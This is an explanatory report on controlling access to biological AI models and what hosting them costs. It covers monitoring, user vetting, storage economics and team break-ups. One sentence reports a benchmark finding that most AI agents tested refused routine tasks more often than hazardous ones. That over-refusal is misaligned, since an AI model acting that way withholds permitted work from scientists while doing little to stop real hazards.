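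Another advantage of Microsoft's scheme over AlphaFold 3's is that an outside committee, rather than the developer, decides who gets access. This wouldn't work for a popular tool, because a committee can read a few applications a week from specialists but couldn't read one from each of the 9,000 people who had used the AlphaGenome API by September 2026.

### Other ways to limit access

The unnamed organizations in Carter and Butchello's case studies control access in very different ways. A small foundation that shares datasets for training biological models asks people to request access by email, then gives them a password and an API key. It has mostly dealt with people it already knows, so it hasn't needed formal checks. It restricts access mainly to let the scientists who produced the data publish first.

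A US national laboratory uses several access tiers. It has published some of its tools in full and will share its generative design models with vetted partners. Systems that combine those models with laboratory experiments are available only on site, where staff supervise every visitor.

Another US national laboratory doesn't let outsiders run its model, which uses detailed local information to predict how an epidemic would spread through the US population. Federal agencies describe the scenarios that interest them, and the laboratory runs the model and explains the results in briefings. The agencies get expert help as well as predictions, but the laboratory's computing capacity limits how many requests it can handle.

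Most of these organizations assessed their tools' risks case by case, with little guidance. Two developers with similar models could easily reach different decisions, and neither could cite a standard if a rejected applicant complained.

### Whether open general models meet level 2

Carter and Butchello say that at level 2, the full model should go only to identifiable, legitimate users. Evo 2 and ESM3-open, the downloadable version of ESM3, closely match their example of this level.

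Evo 2 doesn't meet this standard, because anyone can download its weights. ESM3-open comes closer, because EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* requires users to accept its terms and requires any organization that uses the model to be non-commercial. The licence alone isn't enough for level 2, because accepting it is only a declaration by the user, and the host is supposed to check the user's email address and affiliation itself.

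Level 2 fits these models better than level 1. Both teams left viral data out of training, which they could cite as a reason for level 1, but users can restore some of the missing ability with further training.

Adding checks to either model now would achieve very little, because people already have copies. The framework is more useful for the next general model. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought requiring users to register with a confirmed email address and affiliation would reduce risk without burdening them much. This requirement would still be a clear change from current practice.

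### What a host can monitor

An API host can record which account sent each query, when it arrived and what it contained. The simplest way to monitor use is to count queries. If an account suddenly sends 100 times its usual number, its owner may be sharing the key, copying the model's answers to train a rival model, or just starting a larger study. Carter and Butchello suggest extra identity checks for the heaviest users. But volume is weak evidence of harmful intent, because large genetic studies need many thousands of predictions and someone planning harm might need only a few.

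The pattern of queries is more informative. A host could notice that an account registered for research on crop enzymes has started to submit proteins from human viruses. There may be a good explanation, such as a new project, so the sensible response is to ask the user.

A host can also screen what users enter. For example, software could flag a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and the host could then contact the user or refuse to run the model. A few participants in Carter and Butchello's project suggested a link to law enforcement in serious cases. Carter and Butchello say that many of these methods are underdeveloped and need investment before they can catch real risks without hindering useful research.

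*AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, a 2026 NTI article by Yassif, Teran and Palmer, describes an early screening method for tools that design a protein to attach to a chosen target. The method checks the target because new designs may resemble nothing in nature, which makes them hard to judge. The target is easier to check because the user has to enter it and experts can list known targets of concern in advance. The software compares the entered protein with that list by likely function and shape as well as sequence. So far the method covers only this type of tool, and its list needs more work.

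Monitoring also reduces confidentiality. A submitted sequence can reveal what a laboratory is working on months before it publishes, and the host or its sister company may be a competitor. If a hospital submits a long list of one patient's rare variants, the list could identify that patient. Neither problem arises with downloaded weights. Google DeepMind may keep a record of who downloaded AlphaFold 3 even after that person deletes the linked Google account, but it can't see which proteins the person studies.

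Hosts can limit the harm to privacy by letting software do the screening, having staff read only flagged queries, deleting the rest after a fixed period and telling users who can see the logs. If the period is short, hosts may miss some misuse that would show up only over many months. This matters little for a low-risk model, so hosts should favor privacy there. There is more reason to keep records for longer with a level 4 model, and hosts should tell users about this before they apply.

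### "Know Your Scientist"

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that hosts should pay more attention to who the user is than to what the model produces, because current filters can't reliably recognize a dangerous biological design.

Users can get around a keyword filter by choosing different words. A similarity search compares a design with known pathogens and toxins, so it can miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. Programs that assign functions to proteins have many gaps, and no program can reliably predict from a sequence whether something will cause disease. Strict filters will block vaccine researchers, but if a host loosens them, some dangerous designs will get through.

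The BioSecBench-Refusal results support part of this argument, because nearly all the AI agents tested refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

The alternative comes from banking. Banks can't tell from one payment whether money is criminal, so regulators make them verify each customer's identity and watch the account over time. Feldman and colleagues adapt this into three tiers:

1. Researchers apply through their university, company or other institution. The institution confirms who they are and vouches for their planned use, and the host decides which institutions it trusts.
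2. Software screens the model's outputs as the user works. If something looks concerning and doesn't fit the stated purpose, the host can hold the result while a person reviews it.
3. The host looks at each user's behavior over a longer period. Several small warning signs can together lead to a review, and only a person can suspend the account.

Suppose a scientist registered to develop influenza vaccines generates sequences that look like viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If a scientist registered to study mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, generates the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further. A filter that checked only the sequences would have to treat both scientists the same way.

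The proposal keeps a content filter as its second tier but changes what happens after an alarm. Because a person who knows the project reviews the result, a false alarm delays the scientist's work but doesn't end it. That only holds if the review is quick, and Feldman and colleagues leave the timing to each host.

Under the proposal, an institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse tools could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share a list of expelled users so that those users couldn't move to another service. But each host would also handle its own appeals, so one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of every major tool. A shared list should have a common appeals process before anyone uses it.

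Hosts would also exclude people and organizations on US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. These lists are appealing because they are objective. However, the Entity List is an export control tool and includes Chinese universities for reasons such as military ties, so a biologist at one of them could lose access to a protein model without any sign of biological risk.

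Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't control open models, that a government could set up a fake institution, and that a trusted scientist could misuse a tool slowly enough to avoid notice. They expect it to work best against people acting alone.

The proposal suits level 4 models better than ordinary ones. Feldman and colleagues would accept a lower standard of institutional trust for small protein models, but would still require users to apply through an institution. Carter and Butchello would let everyone use such models through an API. Their approach is more sensible for low-risk tools, where the burden of paperwork on scientists would outweigh any harm it could plausibly prevent. For the riskiest tools, "Know Your Scientist" adds a useful safeguard by keeping the institution responsible after the user gets access.

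### Bias toward rich institutions

Critics worry that user checks favor established institutions. Carter and Butchello agree that measures of legitimacy often work against people at newer and poorer organizations, especially in the Global South. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person rather than an automated check assess the evidence.

"Know Your Scientist" proposes a partial solution for independent researchers, in which an institution can sponsor a visitor or outside collaborator if it vets the person and takes responsibility for any misuse. But the sponsor risks its own access and gets little in return, so many universities would probably decline. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that hosts treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a possible warning sign. That would be unfair to people whose only problem is that they don't know anyone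 at a university.

Banks have often dropped whole groups of customers, including charities and money-transfer companies that serve poor countries, because checking them cost more than their business was worth. A host with a small staff could likewise exclude institutes it doesn't recognize.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces this problem as it designs an AI platform for users around the world. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that riskier tools on the platform will need stricter checks. CEPI discussed the plan at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to consider local context, under representative and transparent governance.

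CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria that it sets in advance, which is hard to combine with judgment about local context. The host could do both by fixing what applicants must prove and accepting several kinds of proof. A letter from a health ministry could count as much as a university email address. The host would also need to publish refusals by country so that others could tell whether the flexible rules were working.

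### Fear of disclosing research interests

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves, because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Some scientists outside the United States might also distrust a platform run by a US national laboratory.

The best reply is to collect less information about users. Under the framework, people don't have to give their name to access a level 1 model or to use a level 2 model through an API. People who download a level 2 model give their affiliation but don't have to describe a project. Hosts can also let an independent or international organization hold the records.

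This doesn't fully answer the concern at levels 3 and 4, where the host needs to know what the scientist is doing. "Know Your Scientist" would add to that concern, since the university, the host and possibly a government agency would all know about the project. A scientist with a politically sensitive topic may reasonably decide not to use the tool. That is a loss, but a small one if hosts limit these checks to the few models that need them.

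### Journals' openness rules

Most scientific journals and many funders require scientists to make their data and tools openly available, so restricting access can make publishing harder. The national laboratory that keeps its epidemic model closed told Carter and Butchello that very few journals would accept its results.

*Science* made an exception for the Microsoft team's paper. It first rejected the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The scheme with IBBIS solved this by letting qualified scientists get the missing details. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to deal with dangerous information.

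It is only one paper, from a team with a wealthy sponsor. A university group couldn't easily pay for a permanent committee, so this approach will stay rare unless journals or funders share the work. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals create or support access platforms.

### Open substitutes

User checks prevent little misuse if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. Anyone refused AlphaFold 3's weights can use Boltz or Chai-1, so a strict identity check on another structure predictor would inconvenience honest users but stop almost no malicious ones. Feldman and colleagues accept this point and say their system can apply to a tool only if its developers don't make it open source. They suggest the US government could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable models on monitored servers.

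The objection is much weaker for a model trained on data that nobody else has, as long as the data stay restricted too. For this reason, Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biosecurity program, argues for controls on large new datasets.

Before building any checks, a developer should look for public models with the same capabilities as its own. If one exists, the effort is better spent on other work. Otherwise, the checks will limit access to those capabilities until a rival publishes a comparable model, and the developer should review the checks when that happens.

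### NTI's planned platform

Many developers can't run these checks alone, especially those in university groups where staff change often. A shared platform could run the checks for them and apply the same standards to every model. It could also let scientists compare similar tools, which would give them a reason to visit besides the security rules.

When it announced the framework, NTI said it would explore building a platform to demonstrate managed access. A month later, Yassif wrote more firmly that NTI would define a clear set of risk tiers and develop the platform with partners.

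There is no public sign that the framework exists yet. In a September 2026 review of its work, NTI still described it as "proposed". The prototype NTI presented there serves a different purpose. It attaches a signed record to a DNA sequence showing how someone designed the sequence.

Developers who want to manage access now can use Hugging Face to require users to register and accept a licence, which covers part of level 2. For levels 3 and 4, they need their own reviewers or a partner such as IBBIS. CEPI's platform may become the first large test of tiered checks on biological AI tools, but Carter and Olsen wrote in 2026 that its technical development was only beginning.

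## What it costs to build an interface and keep it running

Checking users takes staff time, and most release routes have other running costs, even when users pay nothing. A developer who publishes weights can stop spending money soon afterwards, but one who opens an API or a search page has to pay for it every year. By the time the money runs out, other scientists may have built software that depends on the service.

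### Which costs pass to users

A developer's costs are for computing, storage, building the interface, documentation, user support, legal work, checks on users, and upkeep. Upkeep includes fixing faults, closing security holes, and keeping the data current.

| Route | What the developer pays for | What the user pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Documentation, a licence and some support | A GPU, installation and later repairs |
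| API | GPUs that stay on, monitoring, support, upkeep | An ordinary computer and the time to write a script |
| Web server | The same as an API, plus the design and testing of a page | Very little, apart from time in a queue |
| Precomputed database | One very large calculation, storage, downloads, a search page | Nothing for a few lookups; disk space for bulk files |
| Paid cloud service | Packaging the model, contracts, customer support | GPU rental, a licence fee and an administrator |
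| Assistant or consumer app | A connector, and repairs when either side changes | Sometimes a subscription |

When a developer releases only weights, users need their own hardware, but installing the model may cost them more than renting a GPU. Scoring 5,000 variants with AlphaGenome takes about 83 minutes, which would cost roughly $4 on an 80-gigabyte GPU at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. Installing the model could take a skilled person a day. If 1,000 laboratories each did this, they would spend about four and a half person-years in total. A shared web page that takes one engineer a year to build would take less work overall, but the developer would have to pay the engineer.

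Developers can also share support work with users. Google Cloud sends customers' questions about biology and predictions to a public community forum, where other users can help answer them. Its own support team handles only billing, quotas and technical faults.

### Legal work and user checks

The smaller of the six organizations in Carter and Butchello's case studies worried most about cost. The foundation that shares datasets for training biological models found that one standard licence didn't suit all the scientists who supplied data. Working out an alternative required a lot of time and legal fees. The foundation still pays for hosting, must track each dataset's conditions, and worries about its legal liability.

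A small international organization that held sensitive data and software from a DNA-screening study expected two further costs: staff time to check each applicant and, possibly, legal review of the data agreements and export rules. By contrast, one US national laboratory reported no difficulty with staff, computing or licences, because it already had all three.

The interviews show what kinds of costs to expect, but Carter and Butchello give no figures. As a rough estimate for user checks, a person who spends 20 minutes on each application would need 3,000 hours to review 9,000 of them, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. An automatic email check takes almost no staff time, so the choice between level 2 and level 3 of the framework greatly affects a developer's workload.

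Several interviewees said that template licences would save small groups money. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for them and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That seems a good use of grant money, since one good template could save dozens of universities from each doing the same legal work.

### Answering queries on demand

At $3 an hour, a GPU that runs all year costs about $26,000. If AlphaGenome scores one variant per second, that GPU can handle 31.5 million variants a year, at less than a tenth of a cent each.

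Few academic services are that busy. If users send only 10,000 queries a year to the same GPU, each query costs about $2.60. A host can save money by switching the machine off between jobs, but then users have to wait for it to start. Google Cloud lets customers add machines automatically as demand grows, but the AlphaGenome service needs at least one machine.

Large services use their GPUs more efficiently. The AlphaGenome API was receiving about a million requests a day in January 2026. If each took one second and they arrived evenly, 12 GPUs could handle them, for about $315,000 a year at the assumed price. Google owns its chips and presumably pays less, but a university offering the same service would need about that much for computing alone.

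### What it costs to store the Atlas

The Atlas holds one petabyte of predictions for 9 billion variants, or about 110 kilobytes per variant. That fits its average of 27,000 predictions per variant, if each takes four bytes.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists a standard rate of $0.000027397 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per hour in many US regions. A petabyte is about 931,000 gibibytes, so storing the Atlas would cost an outside customer about $18,600 a month, or $224,000 a year. Archive storage, the cheapest class, would cut this to about $13,000 a year, but it is meant for data that people rarely read, so it wouldn't suit a search page.

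*Google Cloud Storage Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026) puts the extra charge for downloads at $0.12 per gigabyte, falling to $0.08 for large volumes. Sending one copy of the whole Atlas would cost about $80,000, while sending the 88.5-gigabyte file of AVI scores would cost about $11. A host can pay these charges or pass them on to the person who downloads the data.

Most of the money goes on hosting the full predictions for every tissue, which very few universities could afford. The three smaller files that researchers can download total 393 gigabytes and would cost only about $90 a year to store, so any university could afford to host the rankings.

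### When precomputing becomes cheaper

Precomputing costs more at the start, because the developer runs the model on every variant, including those that nobody will ever look up. After that, each lookup is almost free. The two methods cost the same when the number of queries reaches this level:

break-even queries = variants stored + (total storage cost ÷ cost of one live query)

If a GPU costs $3 an hour and processes one variant per second, a live query costs about $0.00083. Running all 9 billion variants would take 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $7.5 million. The table shows how these costs change with the assumptions. It excludes the costs of staff, downloads and idle GPUs.

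| Scenario | Computing | Storage | Break-even queries | Queries per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 billion variants, kept for three years | $7.5 million | $670,000 | 9.8 billion | 9 million |
| The same, but replaced after one year | $7.5 million | $224,000 | 9.3 billion | 25 million |
| The same for three years, with computing ten times cheaper | $750,000 | $670,000 | 17 billion | 16 million |
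| Only 7 million popular variants, kept for three years | $5,800 | $520 | 7.6 million | 7,000 |

In the first scenario, the break-even point is an average of 1.09 lookups per variant within three years. Reaching it would take nine times as many daily queries as the API was getting in January 2026. Cheaper computing raises the break-even point because each avoided live run saves less money.

Very large studies could change the result. Gareth Hawkes's search for links to body mass index covered hundreds of millions of variants. If each study like this looked up 300 million variants, 33 of them in three years would justify storing everything. But researchers who had to pay about $250,000 for the live runs would probably not do the study. The main benefit of the Atlas is research that would otherwise never happen, so a comparison based only on saved computing undervalues it.

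A developer with less money than Google can store only some answers. It can start with the variants that people are most likely to ask about, as in the last row of the table, or run the model on request and keep each answer. Under the first scenario's assumptions, storing an answer for three years costs about 9% as much as calculating it again, so keeping it saves money if there is more than about a 9% chance that someone will ask for it again within that time.

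Both methods also limit the loss when a new model makes the stored predictions outdated. AlphaGenome 2 came out nine weeks after the Atlas opened. The old predictions are still useful, but a developer who had expected to spread the cost over three years might have to pay for the calculation again much sooner. A complete atlas from the new model could also cost far more, because AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions only for the cells the user names. If each cell type needed its own run, covering 100 cell types would take 900 billion runs.

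### Who pays

Google gives academics free access to AlphaGenome and charges companies a licence fee. It doesn't publish the fee, so outsiders can't tell whether paying customers cover the cost of free use. They may not need to, since the free service also brings Google prestige and future cloud customers. The weakness is that academics depend on Google, which could end free access.

EMBL-EBI, part of a research organization funded largely by European governments, hosts the AlphaFold Database. Storage is a small part of the expense, and staff cost much more. The Atlas is more than 30 times larger than the AlphaFold Database, which would cost less than $7,500 a year to store at the Atlas's rates. Twenty-nine people wrote *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, the paper on that year's update, including twelve at EMBL-EBI and nine at Google DeepMind.

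A database can go out of date even when a public host keeps it online. Before that update, the AlphaFold Database was several years behind UniProt and lacked many newly described proteins. This happened despite its wealthy partner and more than 4.5 million users, so a less famous database could easily fall further behind.

University groups usually run free servers on research grants, which tend to last a few years and fund new research rather than repairs. Carter and Butchello point out that many academic developers have no money for managed access and that their institutions lack the staff or equipment for it. A server may also depend on one doctoral student who graduates before the grant ends.

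National computing centers can offer more stability. Researchers can use AlphaGenome at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and AlphaFold 2 through Galaxy Australia without buying a GPU. Taxpayers cover most of the cost, but users have to wait in queues and work within quotas. Interviewees at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that their labs could host even very large biological models. But a center that is accountable to one government may have to put its own country's scientists first, so it can't be the only host for a tool with users worldwide.

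Commercial hosts pass the cost to users. Neurosnap's *Use ESMFold* page, for example, offers a protein structure model from Meta in return for credits. The developer pays nothing, and the host has a reason to keep the page working as long as enough customers use it. A model with 50 specialist users will probably never attract such a host.

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to a Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), most of the original authors had moved to other teams during the previous year, some to projects built around Gemini, Google's general AI model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the original paper's DeepMind authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared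 a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic.

Pushmeet Kohli said that DeepMind had spent nine years building teams around single scientific problems such as protein folding. It now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that help scientists with many kinds of research and may eventually automate some of it.

Randolph reported in August, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the database and AlphaFold Server had stayed online. A DeepMind spokesperson told her that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the services had been running for some time without the full team. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold 2 dominated in 2020, found the decision to break up the team unsurprising because DeepMind had met its own goal.

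Database users are in a safer position than server users because EMBL-EBI can keep the stored structures online whatever Google decides, while AlphaFold Server depends on Google alone. But neither service will improve much unless someone works on the underlying model. Researchers still struggle to predict the shapes of the many proteins that switch between several, and other groups will now have to do most of that work. Several already have models as good as AlphaFold 3, so the break-up should do little harm to the field.

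### What happened to Meta's protein services

Meta cut its protein team much more abruptly, laying off the whole group of about a dozen researchers in spring 2023. In 2022 the team had released ESMFold, which predicted protein structures up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurately, and an atlas of 617 million predicted structures from microbes (The Decoder). When news of the layoffs came out in summer 2023, The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether Meta would keep the atlas and the prediction service running.

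The atlas and its API both outlived the team by years. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, a comparison of three models published in January 2026, got its ESMFold predictions from the atlas's API. In spring 2026, the documentation for AtomGPTLab's *Protein Fold*, a web app for predicting structures, still listed Meta's API as the source of its single-protein predictions. Even a public institute, EMBL-EBI, fetched structures from the atlas for its microbial protein website, according to its article *New MGnify Proteins web resources launched*.

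The service still runs, but development has stopped. Meta last updated the public code in February 2024 and then archived it, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. People who use the old API therefore get predictions from a 2022 model. Martin Steinegger's group found that this version wasn't especially good at unusual proteins, particularly those from environmental samples, which make up the atlas. An outdated service like this can mislead newcomers, who may not realize that better models exist.

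The researchers continued their work elsewhere. Alex Rives, who had led the team at Meta, became chief scientist of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3. Biohub, a nonprofit started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, later recruited the company's team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). The company's API moved to a Biohub address, so users had to update their programs. Some of the code still contains the old service's name.

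In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released a free model, ESMFold2, and a free atlas of 1.1 billion structures. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the atlas has about 300 million more structures than the last version of Meta's, and companies can use the model too. Users ended up with something better than they had lost, but only because the scientists stayed together and found new funders, one of them a charity whose co-founder runs Meta, and other developers can't count on doing the same.

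### What public weights protect, and what they don't

If a model's weights are public, others can keep running it after its developer loses interest. Meta released ESMFold's code and weights under the MIT licence, so anyone may host the model. NVIDIA's *meta / esmfold* describes the company's hosted version and states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. If Meta's API closed, users could switch to NVIDIA or Neurosnap, or run ESMFold themselves.

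AlphaGenome's users have only part of this protection. A university that has downloaded the first model can keep running it if Google closes the API, as long as it follows the terms. A company on Google Cloud can't switch to the public weights, because their licence doesn't allow it. Nobody outside Google has the weights of AlphaGenome 2, so if Google closed that model's API, scientists couldn't repeat their own published analyses that used it.

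Weights also don't replace stored predictions, because recalculating the Atlas from AlphaGenome's weights would cost millions of dollars at the prices assumed here. Complete copies of the predictions are a much better backup. Meta's atlas could be downloaded in bulk through Hugging Face, and its 15 terabytes would cost about $3,400 a year to store on Google Cloud. The *ESM Atlas* entry in Amazon's Registry of Open Data on AWS now includes the data from Biohub's version, so scientists have a source besides Biohub's own website.

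Some models also need a service that isn't in the download. For example, many people run Boltz through ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, which uses ColabFold's academic server to search for related proteins. When that server stops responding, these users have to wait. A member of the ChimeraX team explained on the ChimeraX-users mailing list that the team has no control over the server and no substitute for it. The server has about 2 terabytes of memory so that it can finish each search in 30 to 60 seconds. The team got searches to work on an ordinary machine with 64 gigabytes, in a batch of 500, but that is little help to someone who wants a single structure quickly.

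Clinicians and bench biologists gain least from public weights, because they would still need someone to run the model and rebuild the website. A developer can protect them by promising several months' notice before closing a service, publishing the website's code, and naming another organization that will take over. Microsoft named such an organization for its restricted biosecurity data, but few scientific services have a similar plan.

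### Whether AI coding agents have made interfaces cheaper

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from instructions in ordinary language, have almost certainly made it cheaper to build a first version of a search page. There is much less evidence on the full cost of an interface. The closest example is Paper2Agent, whose AlphaGenome agent did better than a general coding agent given the same code. This suggests that developers can automate part of the work but still need to test the result against known answers.

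To estimate how much coding agents could save, suppose a university group needs an engineer for four months to build a web server and for a quarter of each year afterwards to maintain it and help users. The engineer costs $150,000 a year, and the server has one GPU that is always on.

| Cost over five years | Without coding agents | Agents do 80% of the building | Agents also halve upkeep and support |
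|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Upkeep and support | $187,500 | $187,500 | $93,750 |
| GPU | $131,400 | $131,400 | $131,400 |
| Total | $368,900 | $328,900 | $235,150 |

If agents only make the interface cheaper to build, they save just 11% of the total cost, because most of the spending comes after it is built. The saving rises to 36% if agents also take over half of the maintenance and support. They can probably repair broken software and draft answers to routine questions, but a biologist who asks whether a strange prediction is believable still needs an expert. Agents also don't lower the price of GPUs.

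Coding agents may save more by making some interfaces unnecessary. A biologist who can't program can now ask an agent to write the short script that the AlphaGenome API requires. A developer with little money could then offer an API with clear documentation and a skill for agents instead of a custom web page. This would suit biologists who can recognize a wrong tissue or genome version, but others would still be safer with a page that sets these correctly.
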